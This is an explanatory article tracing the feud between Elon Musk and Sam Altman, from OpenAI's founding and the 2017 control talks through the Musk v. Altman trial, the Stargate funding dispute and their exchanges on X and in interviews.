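# The public feud between Elon Musk and Sam Altman on X and in interviews

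## How two founders of OpenAI became rivals

Elon Musk and Sam Altman are two of the eleven founders of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT and began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Altman is now its chief executive. Musk, who also heads the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competing AI company, xAI, in 2023. Since then they have attacked each other in interviews, in court and on X, the social network that Musk owns. Observers disagree about what the feud is mainly about, and much of that disagreement concerns what happened between 2015 and 2018.

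### A shared worry and a nonprofit

Musk was warning about AI before OpenAI existed. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter, which he later bought and renamed X, that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. By 2016 he was particularly worried about DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory. On 19 February 2016 he told colleagues at OpenAI by email that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" was rising every year and would likely pass 10% within two or three years. He added that it was better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, so he already saw DeepMind as both a danger and a competitor.

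Altman's early statements were at least as stark. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. On 20 November 2015, a few weeks before OpenAI's launch, he proposed to Musk that the bylaws require the board's consent before the laboratory released any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that the researchers' contracts refer to that rule.

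The two had been planning the laboratory since at least June 2015, when Altman emailed Musk a five-part plan that The Verge (2026) lists among the trial exhibits. They feared that Google would be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and that one company would then control it. A nonprofit seemed the natural way to counter that. OpenAI argued in its December 2015 launch announcement that a laboratory with no need to earn a financial return could concentrate on benefiting humanity.

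Musk had doubts about that form from the start. In his reply to Altman's November email, he called the structure less than optimal and suggested "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary American company). He still funded the nonprofit. Published figures for his donations differ, but he put them at $38 million in sworn testimony quoted in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026).

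Most of the emails from these years are public because OpenAI (2024) released them while it was fighting Musk in court. OpenAI chose which emails to publish and wrote the commentary, but the emails give a more mixed picture than the commentary does.

### The negotiations of 2017 and the split

The cost of computing became a problem for the nonprofit. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the founder who led OpenAI's research, wrote that the laboratory needed to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. He added that he had reason to believe AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. The next day Greg Brockman, another founder, noted after a meeting that Musk considered a nonprofit the right choice early on but perhaps "not … the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed with him. By the late summer of 2017, the founders were discussing a for-profit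 company but had not settled who would control it.

Musk wanted to control the company, at least at first. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a liaison between him and OpenAI, told Brockman that Musk sounded close to immovable on holding 50 to 60% of the shares. In an email of 13 September, Musk asked for the right to appoint four board members, against three for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever together, and wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company". OpenAI's commentary quotes that phrase but omits the words that follow it, "but this will change quickly". Musk described a board that would grow to about sixteen people, on which he would have 25% of the influence, the minimum he would accept. Two days after the email, his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose on his instructions.

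On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman rejected the terms. They wrote to Musk that, whatever his current intentions, the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". In the same email, they said they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

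Musk ended the talks that day. He told the others to either start something of their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would provide no more money until they committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Each side can cite this exchange in its favor. Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his own initial control, which conflicts with his later complaint that OpenAI became one. But he also put in writing that he would not finance a startup for the others, and Altman endorsed the nonprofit structure eighteen months before OpenAI created a for-profit arm.

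According to OpenAI, Musk then proposed folding the laboratory into Tesla with an initial budget of $1 billion, but the staff did not want to go. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that the only ways forward were a major expansion of OpenAI, of Tesla's AI work, or of both. A day later he called Tesla the only path with any hope of matching Google. The other founders declined, and in February he resigned from the board. The public explanation was a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work, but OpenAI says he left because he had failed to get control.

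Musk left OpenAI expecting it to fail. In December 2018 he put its chance of staying relevant next to Google at 0% without a dramatic change, and said it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". To raise money on that scale, OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit in March 2019, in which investors could earn returns up to a limit. It sent Musk the announcement in advance, and by its account he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the new company. He therefore knew about the for-profit arm almost five years before he sued over it.

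### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and within months was the best-known AI company in the world. In February 2023 Musk complained on Twitter that the open, nonprofit counterweight to Google he had helped create had become a closed, profit-maximising company effectively controlled by Microsoft, its largest investor. He was already unhappy shortly before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI has published a draft reply to him from 23 October 2022 that begins with the concession that "this feels bad" and offers him shares again.

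In March 2023 Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. From then on he was criticising a direct competitor. SpaceX acquired xAI in 2026, and the business is now called SpaceXAI. Time (2026) reported in May that the business was renting out computing capacity to Anthropic, another of OpenAI's rivals, and quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who took this as a sign of weak demand for xAI's own models. SpaceX listed its shares on the stock market in June 2026. Shortly before, the Washington Examiner's *SpaceX confirms IPO filing after Musk's OpenAI court loss* put Musk's expected share of the votes at 85%. He now answers to outside shareholders for Grok, which competes with ChatGPT, though they have little power to overrule him.

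Musk also controls X, where most of the argument happens, and sets the rules Altman must follow when he replies there. He bought the site, then called Twitter, in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and has more than 200 million followers on it.

OpenAI also restructured, completing the process in October 2025 after a long dispute over its plans. Its operating business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that must legally weigh a stated public purpose alongside its owners' returns. The original nonprofit received a 26% stake and Microsoft 27%. In his testimony, Musk described the result as an $800 billion company built on his free funding.

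### Musk v. Altman

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024. That August he brought the case that went to trial, Musk v. Altman, in the federal court in Oakland, against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman, Microsoft and others. His lawyer told the jury that they "stole a charity". According to Fortune (2026), the two claims left by the time of the trial were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The first means using donated money for something other than the charitable purpose it was given for. The second means keeping a gain that in fairness belongs to someone else. Legum puts the damages Musk sought at $134 billion. Shortly before the trial, Musk asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity and that Altman lose his seat on its board.

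OpenAI countersued in April 2025, arguing that Musk could not bear the success of an enterprise he had abandoned, and that he set out to "take down OpenAI" and build a competitor that would lead the field "not for humanity but for Elon Musk" (OpenAI, 2025). It accused him of press attacks, harassing lawsuits, malicious campaigns on X and a "sham bid" for its assets in February 2025. A judge let the counterclaims go ahead in August 2025 (Daily Journal, *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment*, 2025).

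In January 2026 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in Oakland, refused to throw out Musk's main claim, the charitable-trust claim, though she found the evidence unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The verdict was only advisory. The judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

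The verdict leaves open whether Musk was right. A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing, and a claim that misses it fails even if it is true. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline and never reached the allegations (The Decoder, 2026). Musk wrote on X that the judge and jury had never ruled on the merits, "just on a calendar technicality", and he was correct. He also wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves, but the jury made no finding either way. The trial also did not test whether OpenAI is developing AI safely. When Musk's lawyer asked what an expert witness on AI could discuss, Gonzalez Rogers answered that existential risk, the danger that AI might destroy humanity, was outside the scope of the case.

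Musk announced an appeal on the day of the verdict. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, reported on 26 May that his lawyers were preparing it, but a filing remains unconfirmed. Other parts of the case are still open, including Musk's antitrust claims, which the May trial did not cover. On 1 July Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator for those and for all other claims and counterclaims without a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's countersuit was still open on 10 August, when Musk answered its 127 allegations. MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026) reports that he denied having been "incensed" when he left in 2018 and argued that OpenAI had itself behaved too unfairly to ask a court for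 relief.

Musk's companies have fought OpenAI in two further cases. In June 2026 a judge permanently dismissed xAI's suit accusing OpenAI of taking its trade secrets, as Stockopedia's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* reported. In the other case, X Corp and SpaceXAI accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. It goes to a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, in March 2027. Apple settled in September, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), citing Reuters.

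### Three readings of the feud

People commonly explain the feud in one of three ways. Some think it is mainly about competition between the two men's companies. Others think it is mainly about whether OpenAI is developing AI safely and for the public good, and still others think it is mainly about who should direct a very powerful technology.

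## What they have accused each other of on X

Most of the direct exchanges between Musk and Altman have taken place on X, in posts of a sentence or two. Each post has a date and usually an obvious trigger, so the posts offer a rough test of the three readings. A quarrel about safety should be triggered by safety issues, and a commercial one by products and money. Most of the accusations concern character and are hard to check. Musk's claim in January 2025 that OpenAI's partners lacked the money for their largest project is easier to check, because almost two years of financing and construction have followed it.

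### The Stargate exchange

On 21 January 2025, President Donald Trump announced Stargate, a venture to build data centres for OpenAI. Altman stood beside him with Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Larry Ellison of the cloud company Oracle. They promised to spend $100 billion immediately and up to $500 billion over four years. The investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund for AI.

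Within hours Musk wrote on X, "They don't actually have the money." He then added, "SoftBank has well under $10B secured. I have that on good authority." He did not name his source. At the time he ran both xAI and the government's cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency. As Data Center Dynamics pointed out, senior White House officials rarely dispute a president's flagship announcement. Data Center Knowledge's *Musk, Altman Spar Over $100B AI Venture Hyped by Trump* (2025), a Bloomberg report, recalled that Musk had got into trouble for using the word "secured" before. In 2018 he tweeted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private, and in the resulting settlement with the American securities regulator he paid $20 million and gave up the chairmanship of the company.

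Altman first called Musk "the most inspiring entrepreneur of our time". He then wrote that Musk was "wrong, as you surely know", and invited him to visit the first site, which was already under construction. He added that "what is great for the country isn't always what's optimal for your companies", and that he hoped Musk would mostly put America first in his new role. In another post that day, he wrote of Musk, "I don't think he's a nice person or treating us fairly", but said that people had to respect him. When a reporter asked Trump whether Musk's criticism bothered him, Trump said no: "He hates one of the people in the deal." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *President Trump shrugs off Elon Musk's criticism of $500 billion Stargate plan*, took that person to be Altman.

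Altman said Musk's doubts came from business interest, while Trump blamed dislike. Neither gave a figure for the money. Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, told Fox News that Americans should take the president's and the chief executives' word for it.

### Did the partners have the money?

When Musk posted about whether a company "has the money" for a project, he did not distinguish between the cash in its accounts, the capital it has promised and the loans it still expects to raise.

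SoftBank held about $25 billion in cash at the end of September 2024, according to Data Center Knowledge, which judged this too little to deliver on Son's pledge. Fortune's *Elon Musk bashes Trump-backed $500 billion AI mega project* (2025) cites Wall Street Journal figures of roughly $30 billion in cash for SoftBank and $11 billion in cash and securities for Oracle. Together, these holdings would have covered less than half of the first $100 billion. But SoftBank clearly had more than $10 billion, so Musk's second post is wrong if "secured" meant cash. If it meant money formally set aside for Stargate, outsiders could not check it.

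The promised capital was also larger than Musk's figure. Altman reportedly told colleagues that SoftBank and OpenAI would each put in $19 billion for a 40% stake in the venture, while Oracle and MGX would contribute about $7 billion apiece. The total would be roughly $52 billion, about a tenth of the headline sum. These contributions were only planned, and OpenAI was losing money, so it would presumably have had to raise its share from investors first.

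The remaining $450 billion or so was to come from debt and from limited partners, outside investors who put in money without running the venture. SoftBank was considering project finance, in which lenders advance money against a project's future income. It also owned about 90% of Arm, a chip designer then worth around $160 billion, and could borrow against that stake. Builders of power stations and pipelines often raise money this way, and nobody expects them to have the full cost in cash at the start. Musk was right that the money was not there, but whether the data centres would be built depended on whether lenders would come forward.

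### What the partners financed and built

Gardizy (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's Scramble to Get Computing Power After Stargate Stalled*, reported for The Information that the joint venture had no staff more than a year after it was announced. It was also not developing any data centres, and the partners had been arguing over who was responsible for what, according to a summary in The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. OpenAI then tried to build on its own, but for much of 2025 lenders would not back projects of that size for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. It went back to Oracle and SoftBank and made separate deals with them. The account relies on three people involved, and all three companies declined to comment.

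OpenAI sounded much more confident in public. In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced five more sites and said Stargate was ahead of schedule to secure the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts by the end of that year. According to The Information, OpenAI missed its target of getting 10 gigawatts of commitments through SoftBank and Oracle by then, and signed up Amazon, Google and others to make up the shortfall.

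A few months later, in April, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had passed 10 gigawatts, which it had originally meant to reach by 2029. It added that "financing models and partnership structures may evolve". The announcement used a looser definition of the goal. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) explained that the figure counted signed contracts, and that Stargate had turned from a venture of three companies into a "catchall brand" for all of OpenAI's data-centre plans. The research group Epoch AI tracks construction through satellite images, permits and company statements. That same month, its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven American sites with more than 9 gigawatts planned, comparable to New York City's peak demand, but only 0.3 gigawatts in operation, all at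 Abilene in Texas.

Altman was telling the truth about Abilene, the site he invited Musk to visit. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the start of land clearing to May 2024. Because this was almost eight months before Trump announced Stargate, the building work did not show that the new venture had money. SoftBank may not have paid for the site. Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter sharply critical of OpenAI, attributes the funding to a joint venture between the developer Crusoe and two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure. Oracle owns the chips.

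Oracle told investors on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six of the site's eight buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by about 1 November, though Oracle still described the campus as "nearly complete" on 20 November. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the whole site at $31.2 billion. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there and, according to Oracle, the newer Astra model too.

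The sums under discussion have also grown. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, SoftBank's energy business (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). A month earlier, The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026) had described talks about such a project in southern Ohio. The guarantee would be worth US$250 billion (the title gives the figure in Singapore dollars). The project would cost more than US$500 billion, as much as the entire original Stargate plan, and its first phase is due by 2028. If lenders want Nvidia to guarantee OpenAI's debts, they presumably still doubt that OpenAI can pay them.

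In November Oracle raised $20 billion by selling debt and shares, then said it had all the funding it needed for its OpenAI contract. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) notes that Oracle posted the statement a minute after the American markets closed, and that it dismissed in advance any press report to the contrary. Oracle has an interest in reassuring its shareholders, and the statement covers only its own contract. Still, a company takes a legal risk if it makes a false claim like this about its finances.

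Musk's first post therefore accurately described the situation in January 2025. The partners did not have $100 billion ready to spend, let alone $500 billion, and the joint venture they announced did not build the data centres. His figure for SoftBank has no public support. The suggestion that the project was empty now looks the weakest of his claims, because OpenAI is training its models at a site that cost about $31 billion. That is about 6% of $500 billion. Builders have also spent money at other sites, but it is still uncertain whether the rest will be spent. Altman was right about the first site but did not have a good answer about the funding.

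Altman also had a point about Musk's interests. Musk was building his own data centres, and Epoch AI now ranks SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest in the world by power supplied to the computers, with Abilene third. Musk's doubts about the money could still be right, but they are harder to read as a neutral warning.

### The bid for OpenAI and "Scam Altman"

On 10 February 2025, three weeks after the Stargate exchange, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. Altman declined on X and jokingly offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion, a tenth of Musk's bid and far less than the $44 billion Musk had paid for the site. Musk replied, "Swindler". OpenAI's board rejected the offer for OpenAI four days later.

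Musk's $97.4 billion bid could hurt OpenAI even if it failed. OpenAI was planning to restructure, and its nonprofit parent had to receive fair value for giving up control. The public offer made it harder to settle on a lower price. Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI dropped the conversion. That condition fits his stated aim of protecting the charity, but dropping the conversion would also have held back a competitor that needed to raise money. Had OpenAI accepted the bid, Musk would have gained the control he had sought in 2017. The bid is consistent with all three motives, so it is weak evidence for any one of them.

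"Scam Altman" seems to date from the same day, as its earliest widely reported use is in one of Musk's posts about the bid. During the Stargate exchange, Musk was still calling him "Swindly Sam", a nickname modelled on those Trump gives his opponents. Musk accuses Altman of turning a charity into a business for private gain, a claim he took to court and the May 2026 verdict left undecided. "Scam" also implies that Altman meant to deceive his donors from the start, which the lawsuit didn't have to prove. Altman's endorsement of the nonprofit in September 2017 can be read as sincere or as part of such a deception.

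Musk has since applied the label to other matters. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, alleging that they had stolen company secrets to help OpenAI build hardware. Musk wrote, "Scam Altman strikes again." According to *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he then accused Altman of "stealing an open source AI charity" and then all of Apple's phone technology. The suit was only days old and OpenAI denied the allegations, so Musk was presenting an untested claim as fact.

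### Other exchanges, 2025 to 2026

The table lists the bid and five later exchanges. It is a selection, weighted towards those that drew the most press coverage.

| Date | Trigger | Charge | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Musk's group bids $97.4 billion for OpenAI | Musk: OpenAI has abandoned its open, safety-focused purpose | Altman: no, but OpenAI will buy Twitter for $9.74 billion |
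| June 2025 | Two watchdog groups publish "The OpenAI Files", a collection of criticisms of OpenAI's leadership and safety practices | Musk uses the collection against Altman | No direct reply widely reported |
| August 2025 | ChatGPT outranks Grok in Apple's App Store | Musk: Apple unlawfully favours OpenAI | Altman: Musk reportedly manipulates X to help his own companies |
| January 2026 | A post on X links ChatGPT to several deaths | Musk: people should keep their loved ones away from ChatGPT | Altman: more than 50 people have reportedly died in crashes linked to Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system |
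| July 2026 | Apple sues OpenAI; OpenAI and SpaceXAI release rival models | Musk: Altman is a scammer who stole a charity and Apple's technology | Altman: Musk is selling investors on "short-term space datacenters" |
| August 2026 | OpenAI stops working with the maker of Cursor, an AI coding tool | Musk: OpenAI's leaders are untrustworthy and stole a charity | No direct reply widely reported |

Earlier exchanges were often lighter. In November 2023 Altman mocked the humour of the newly launched Grok, and Musk mocked GPT-4 in return. In March 2024, days after filing his first lawsuit, Musk offered to drop it if OpenAI renamed itself "ClosedAI".

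Four of the six quarrels in the table began over money or products, or five of seven if Stargate is included. The other two, over the OpenAI Files and the deaths linked to ChatGPT, concerned safety, though the first was as much about Altman's honesty. These counts depend on how the cases are classified. The bid, for example, could just as well count as a dispute over control.

Even the January 2026 exchange, the clearest case of a safety dispute, was partly an argument about products. Musk warned people not to use ChatGPT, and Altman responded by pointing to Tesla crashes and criticizing decisions made about Grok. Altman also said that Musk sometimes complained that ChatGPT was too restrictive and sometimes that it was too lax. Both men cited figures on deaths, but the figures could not show that a product had caused them. The exchange also had little to do with the fears about very powerful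 AI that brought the two together in 2015.

The July 2026 exchange came closest to open competition. SpaceX had listed its shares the month before, and OpenAI had confidentially filed for its own listing. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the day after SpaceXAI announced Grok 4.5. Altman wrote that many benchmarks suggested his model was the best in the world, but that the surest sign was that "elon is obsessed with me again". When Altman brought up SpaceX's plan to put data centres in orbit, Musk answered, "We start flying them next year", and suggested that Altman, who has no criminal conviction, could come and see them if his parole officer approved.

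The quarrel of August 2026 also had a commercial trigger. RT (2026), a Russian state outlet, reported that Musk insulted OpenAI's leaders and accused them of stealing a nonprofit after the company ended its work with Cursor's developer. Lenta.ru (2026), another Russian site, named his targets as Altman and Brockman, and the Colombian magazine Semana's *Elon Musk insultó a OpenAI y lanzó duro ataque contra Sam Altman* (2026) also covered the outburst. Musk makes this accusation on almost any occasion. At the end of October 2025, Altman complained on X about trying to cancel his order for a Tesla sports car, and in November Musk answered, "You stole a non-profit." A commercial trigger therefore doesn't show that his grievance is purely commercial, and he may well use business disputes to return to an older one.

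In September 2026 both men posted in support of slowing AI development. The press does not seem to have reported any new direct exchange between them from October to early December.

### How much the posts can prove

A post on X is good evidence of what a person chose to say in public and when, but much weaker evidence of why. Both men write for investors, customers and future employees as well as for each other, and a post has little room for supporting evidence. For example, whether Musk's sentence about SoftBank is true depends on what he meant by "secured" and on a source he did not name.

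People can also make serious accusations on X without supporting them. In September 2025, Musk wrote that a former OpenAI researcher who died in 2024 had been murdered. San Francisco's medical examiner had ruled the death a suicide, and the police had found no evidence of foul play.

Views and likes on X are poor evidence of who was winning the argument, because Musk owns X and his company decides which posts its users see. During the App Store quarrel, Altman asked whether Musk would sign an affidavit that he had never directed changes to X's algorithm to hurt competitors or help his own companies. Musk replied that Altman's post had received 3 million views, more than many of Musk's own posts. That shows X had not buried this post, but it doesn't establish whether Musk had ever directed such changes, and the view counts come from X itself.

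Two weeks after Musk complained about competition in the App Store, his companies sued Apple and OpenAI. The case now awaits a jury in Fort Worth. The complaint carries more weight than a post alone would, because Musk was evidently prepared to spend money on it.

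## How each explains the other's motives in interviews

Musk and Altman have more room in interviews than in most posts on X to explain what they think motivates the other, and the interviewer can press them. But they run competing companies, have been opponents in court since February 2024, and are not under oath in interviews. Altman has changed his explanation of Musk's behavior several times since 2023. Musk's accusations have changed less, though he now makes them more harshly.

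### Altman on Musk

At first Altman criticised Musk's manner but credited him with good motives. In March 2023 he told the podcaster Kara Swisher that Musk was "a jerk" with a style he would not want for himself. But he also said that Musk "does really care" and was very stressed about humanity's future, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’* (Prakash, 2023). He did dispute Musk's facts, saying that Microsoft did not control OpenAI or even have a seat on its board. That May, Musk told CNBC that Microsoft might have more control than OpenAI's leaders realised.

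Altman was still praising Musk in September 2023, two months after Musk publicly launched xAI as a competitor. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk is a ‘jerk’ but was a ‘talent magnet’ for OpenAI*, reported that Altman called him a "talent magnet" for the early OpenAI and credited him with unspecified "superpowers". That December, Altman came closest to sharing the blame when he told the New York Times that the quarrel came from "disagreement, mistrust, egos". He compared it to fights within sects and religious orders, where people who want nearly the same thing disagree most fiercely. Mollman (2023), in *Sam Altman sheds light on feud with Elon Musk*, connected this with Altman's earlier remark that Musk cared about a good future with AGI.

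By December 2024 Musk had sued OpenAI twice and was about to take a role in Trump's government. The explanations Altman gave in several interviews around then do not fit together well. At DealBook, a New York Times conference, he said he was "tremendously sad" about the tensions. Entrepreneur's *Here’s What Some of the World’s Most Powerful People Have to Say* quotes him describing Musk as a former "mega hero" who had pushed him to think more ambitiously. Two weeks later he told Bari Weiss of The Free Press, an online news outlet, that Musk was "clearly a bully" who liked getting into fights. *Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘bully’* (Lake, 2024) reported that Altman thought the feud was fundamentally about "OpenAI doing really well".

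In the same conversation, Altman gave Weiss another explanation, saying that Musk "wants the most powerful AI in the world to be controlled by him". If that is Musk's motive, he should object to any rival that might get there first, whereas resentment of OpenAI's success should ease once his own company catches up. When Weiss asked whether the lawsuit was meant to help xAI, Altman told her to ask Musk, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He also said that he still thought of Musk as a friend.

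Altman was harsher in February 2025, the day after he turned down Musk's bid for OpenAI. He told Bloomberg Television that Musk was "probably just trying to slow us down" and that he wished Musk would compete by building a better product. He added that Musk's "whole life" was probably "from a position of insecurity". The phrase made headlines. *Sam Altman says Elon Musk is not a happy person* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) notes that the interviewer had first asked whether the bid came from insecurity about xAI, and that Altman then extended the idea to Musk's whole life.

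In Vanity Fair in October 2026, five months after the verdict, Altman again used the word "bully". *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a ‘Bully’* (Welch, 2026) quotes him as saying that once in a while you had to "punch a bully back in the nose", but that he would "of course" still work with Musk. 凤凰网's *奥特曼：马斯克是霸凌者 得敢于还击他* (2026) adds that he thought Musk respected only people who hit back. Altman would not call himself a saint, but doubted that he was the one to blame. By then he had a practical reason to sound willing to work with Musk. According to the same report, the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and three other companies had signed a White House-backed agreement on voluntary safety measures.

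Between 2023 and early 2025, Altman went from describing Musk as sincere but bad-mannered to describing him as a competitor using lawsuits and takeover bids as tactics. Musk had changed too, since he now ran a rival company and was suing OpenAI. But Altman also had a legal reason to describe him this way, since OpenAI argued much the same thing in its April 2025 countersuit. Altman's 2023 remarks are more persuasive about Musk's sincerity, because he was granting good intentions to a man who was attacking his company.

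Altman's picture of Musk as a habitual bully has some support, since Musk has also feuded with Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Bill Gates of Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Yet Altman told Bloomberg in January 2025 that he could remember no big blow-ups with Musk before the falling-out that led to Musk's departure from OpenAI. He had heard stories of Musk berating people but had not experienced it himself. If his account is accurate, Musk's temperament alone does not explain why their relationship broke down when it did.

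### Musk on Altman

Musk makes three accusations: that Altman took a charity for profit, that Altman cannot be trusted with powerful AI, and that OpenAI neglects safety. He often makes them together, but each needs different evidence.

Musk set out much of his case in an interview with the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin at DealBook on 29 November 2023. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman twelve days earlier, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but he returned within a week.

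Musk was already making the full charity accusation in his 2023 interview with Sorkin. He said he had named OpenAI after open source, the practice of publishing software for anyone to use and modify, and that it had since gone from an open-source foundation to a "$90 billion for-profit corporation with closed source". "Is this legal?" he asked. Rev's transcript, *DealBook Summit 2023 Elon Musk Interview* (2023), shows Sorkin moving straight on to Altman's dismissal. Sorkin could hardly have challenged Musk with the 2017 emails in which Musk himself discussed a for-profit company, because OpenAI had not yet published them. Musk was also simplifying, since the for-profit company still belonged to a structure that the nonprofit's board controlled, which is why the board could dismiss Altman.

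Early in 2025 Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that his experience with OpenAI was like donating money to save a rainforest and then finding that the trees had been cut down, Sportskeeda reported. In a Bloomberg Television interview that February, Altman said, "We're not moving to a for-profit model", though he added that the board was still looking at options. Goldman's *Sam Altman fires back at Elon Musk* also quotes his assurance that the nonprofit was "not going anywhere". OpenAI completed its restructuring eight months later. The nonprofit did continue, as Altman had said, but his denial about the for-profit model did not hold up, which supports part of Musk's charge.

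Musk's language has changed most on whether Altman can be trusted. At DealBook he said he had "mixed feelings about Sam" and that "the ring of power can corrupt", alluding to the magic ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* that corrupts those who hold it. On that view, the danger lies in the position, and it would apply to Musk too if xAI won the race. By October 2024 Musk was describing Altman himself as the danger. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) quotes him telling the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, "I don't trust Sam Altman", and adding that someone untrustworthy should not control the world's most powerful AI. Altman's remark to Weiss about control was a response to this charge, and it accused Musk in turn of being the wrong person to hold that power.

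Musk has not softened his criticism of Altman since losing in court. In October 2026, he called Altman "so deceptive" on the podcast The Builders, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* (2026). Others have made more specific complaints about Altman's honesty. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, for example, testified in May that he had told her something untrue about a safety review.

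Musk's accusations about safety have meant different things at different times. In April 2023 he told Carlson that ChatGPT was politically biased and that he would build an alternative called TruthGPT, which would seek the truth as far as possible. Musk saw bias as a safety problem. A few months earlier he had written on Twitter that training AI to be "woke", which he equated with training it to lie, was "deadly". But he was also announcing a product, and the Associated Press (2023) pointed out that he had called ChatGPT "scary good" just after its release and complained about bias later.

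Sutskever, a member of OpenAI's board, had helped to dismiss Altman. At DealBook, Musk said Sutskever had a strong moral compass, so the reason must have been serious, and he feared that OpenAI had created some "dangerous element of AI". Sorkin suggested the word "discovered", and Musk accepted it. When Sorkin asked whether he really thought OpenAI had discovered something, Musk said, "That'd be my guess." He had already said that he had found nobody who knew the reason.

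Musk's theory that a dangerous discovery led to Altman's dismissal does not match what people involved have said. Helen Toner, who was on the board at the time, told the Wall Street Journal that the dismissal "wasn't about AI safety, it was about a lack of trust", as Fortune (2023) reported. Sutskever wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in it. Toner's explanation does, however, support Musk's charge that Altman cannot be trusted.

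Musk's charges that OpenAI is closed and that it is unsafe are also hard to reconcile. In the same interview he said AI was more dangerous than nuclear bombs and needed regulation. If so, publishing the most powerful systems for anyone to copy would be a strange remedy. Altman had told Swisher that OpenAI kept some of its technology closed to prevent "havoc". Musk could answer that leaving it with one company is worse, but then his objection is about control as much as safety. Sorkin reminded Musk that he now owned an AI business and asked why he favoured regulating AI when he had so often fought regulators elsewhere. Musk talked about how many rules his other companies obeyed and did not address his stake in AI.

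His most recent proposal is more concrete. On The Builders, he suggested that rival laboratories check one another's models before release. These checks would apply to SpaceXAI as well as OpenAI, so the proposal is more consistent with a real concern about safety than another insult would be. The checks would also let each company see its competitors' unreleased products.

### Claims that events could test

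Much of what the two men say about each other cannot be tested. Nobody can establish that Musk's whole life comes from insecurity, or that power has corrupted Altman. "Bully" and "deceptive" are a little easier to test, since particular threats or false statements can count as evidence, but people will disagree about how many are needed to justify the word.

Some of Altman's remarks are easier to check. He told Weiss that OpenAI did not "throw tomatoes back and forth on Twitter". But he had mocked Grok there a year earlier, and a month after the interview he was arguing with Musk about Stargate on X while telling his own staff to ignore Musk's comments. Before the trial, in Core Memory's podcast *The Great Reset At OpenAI* with Greg Brockman, Altman said he was worried that Musk would drop the lawsuit before it reached court. Musk went through with it and testified. That is some evidence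 that Musk wanted more than publicity, though a trial could also help a competitor slow OpenAI down.

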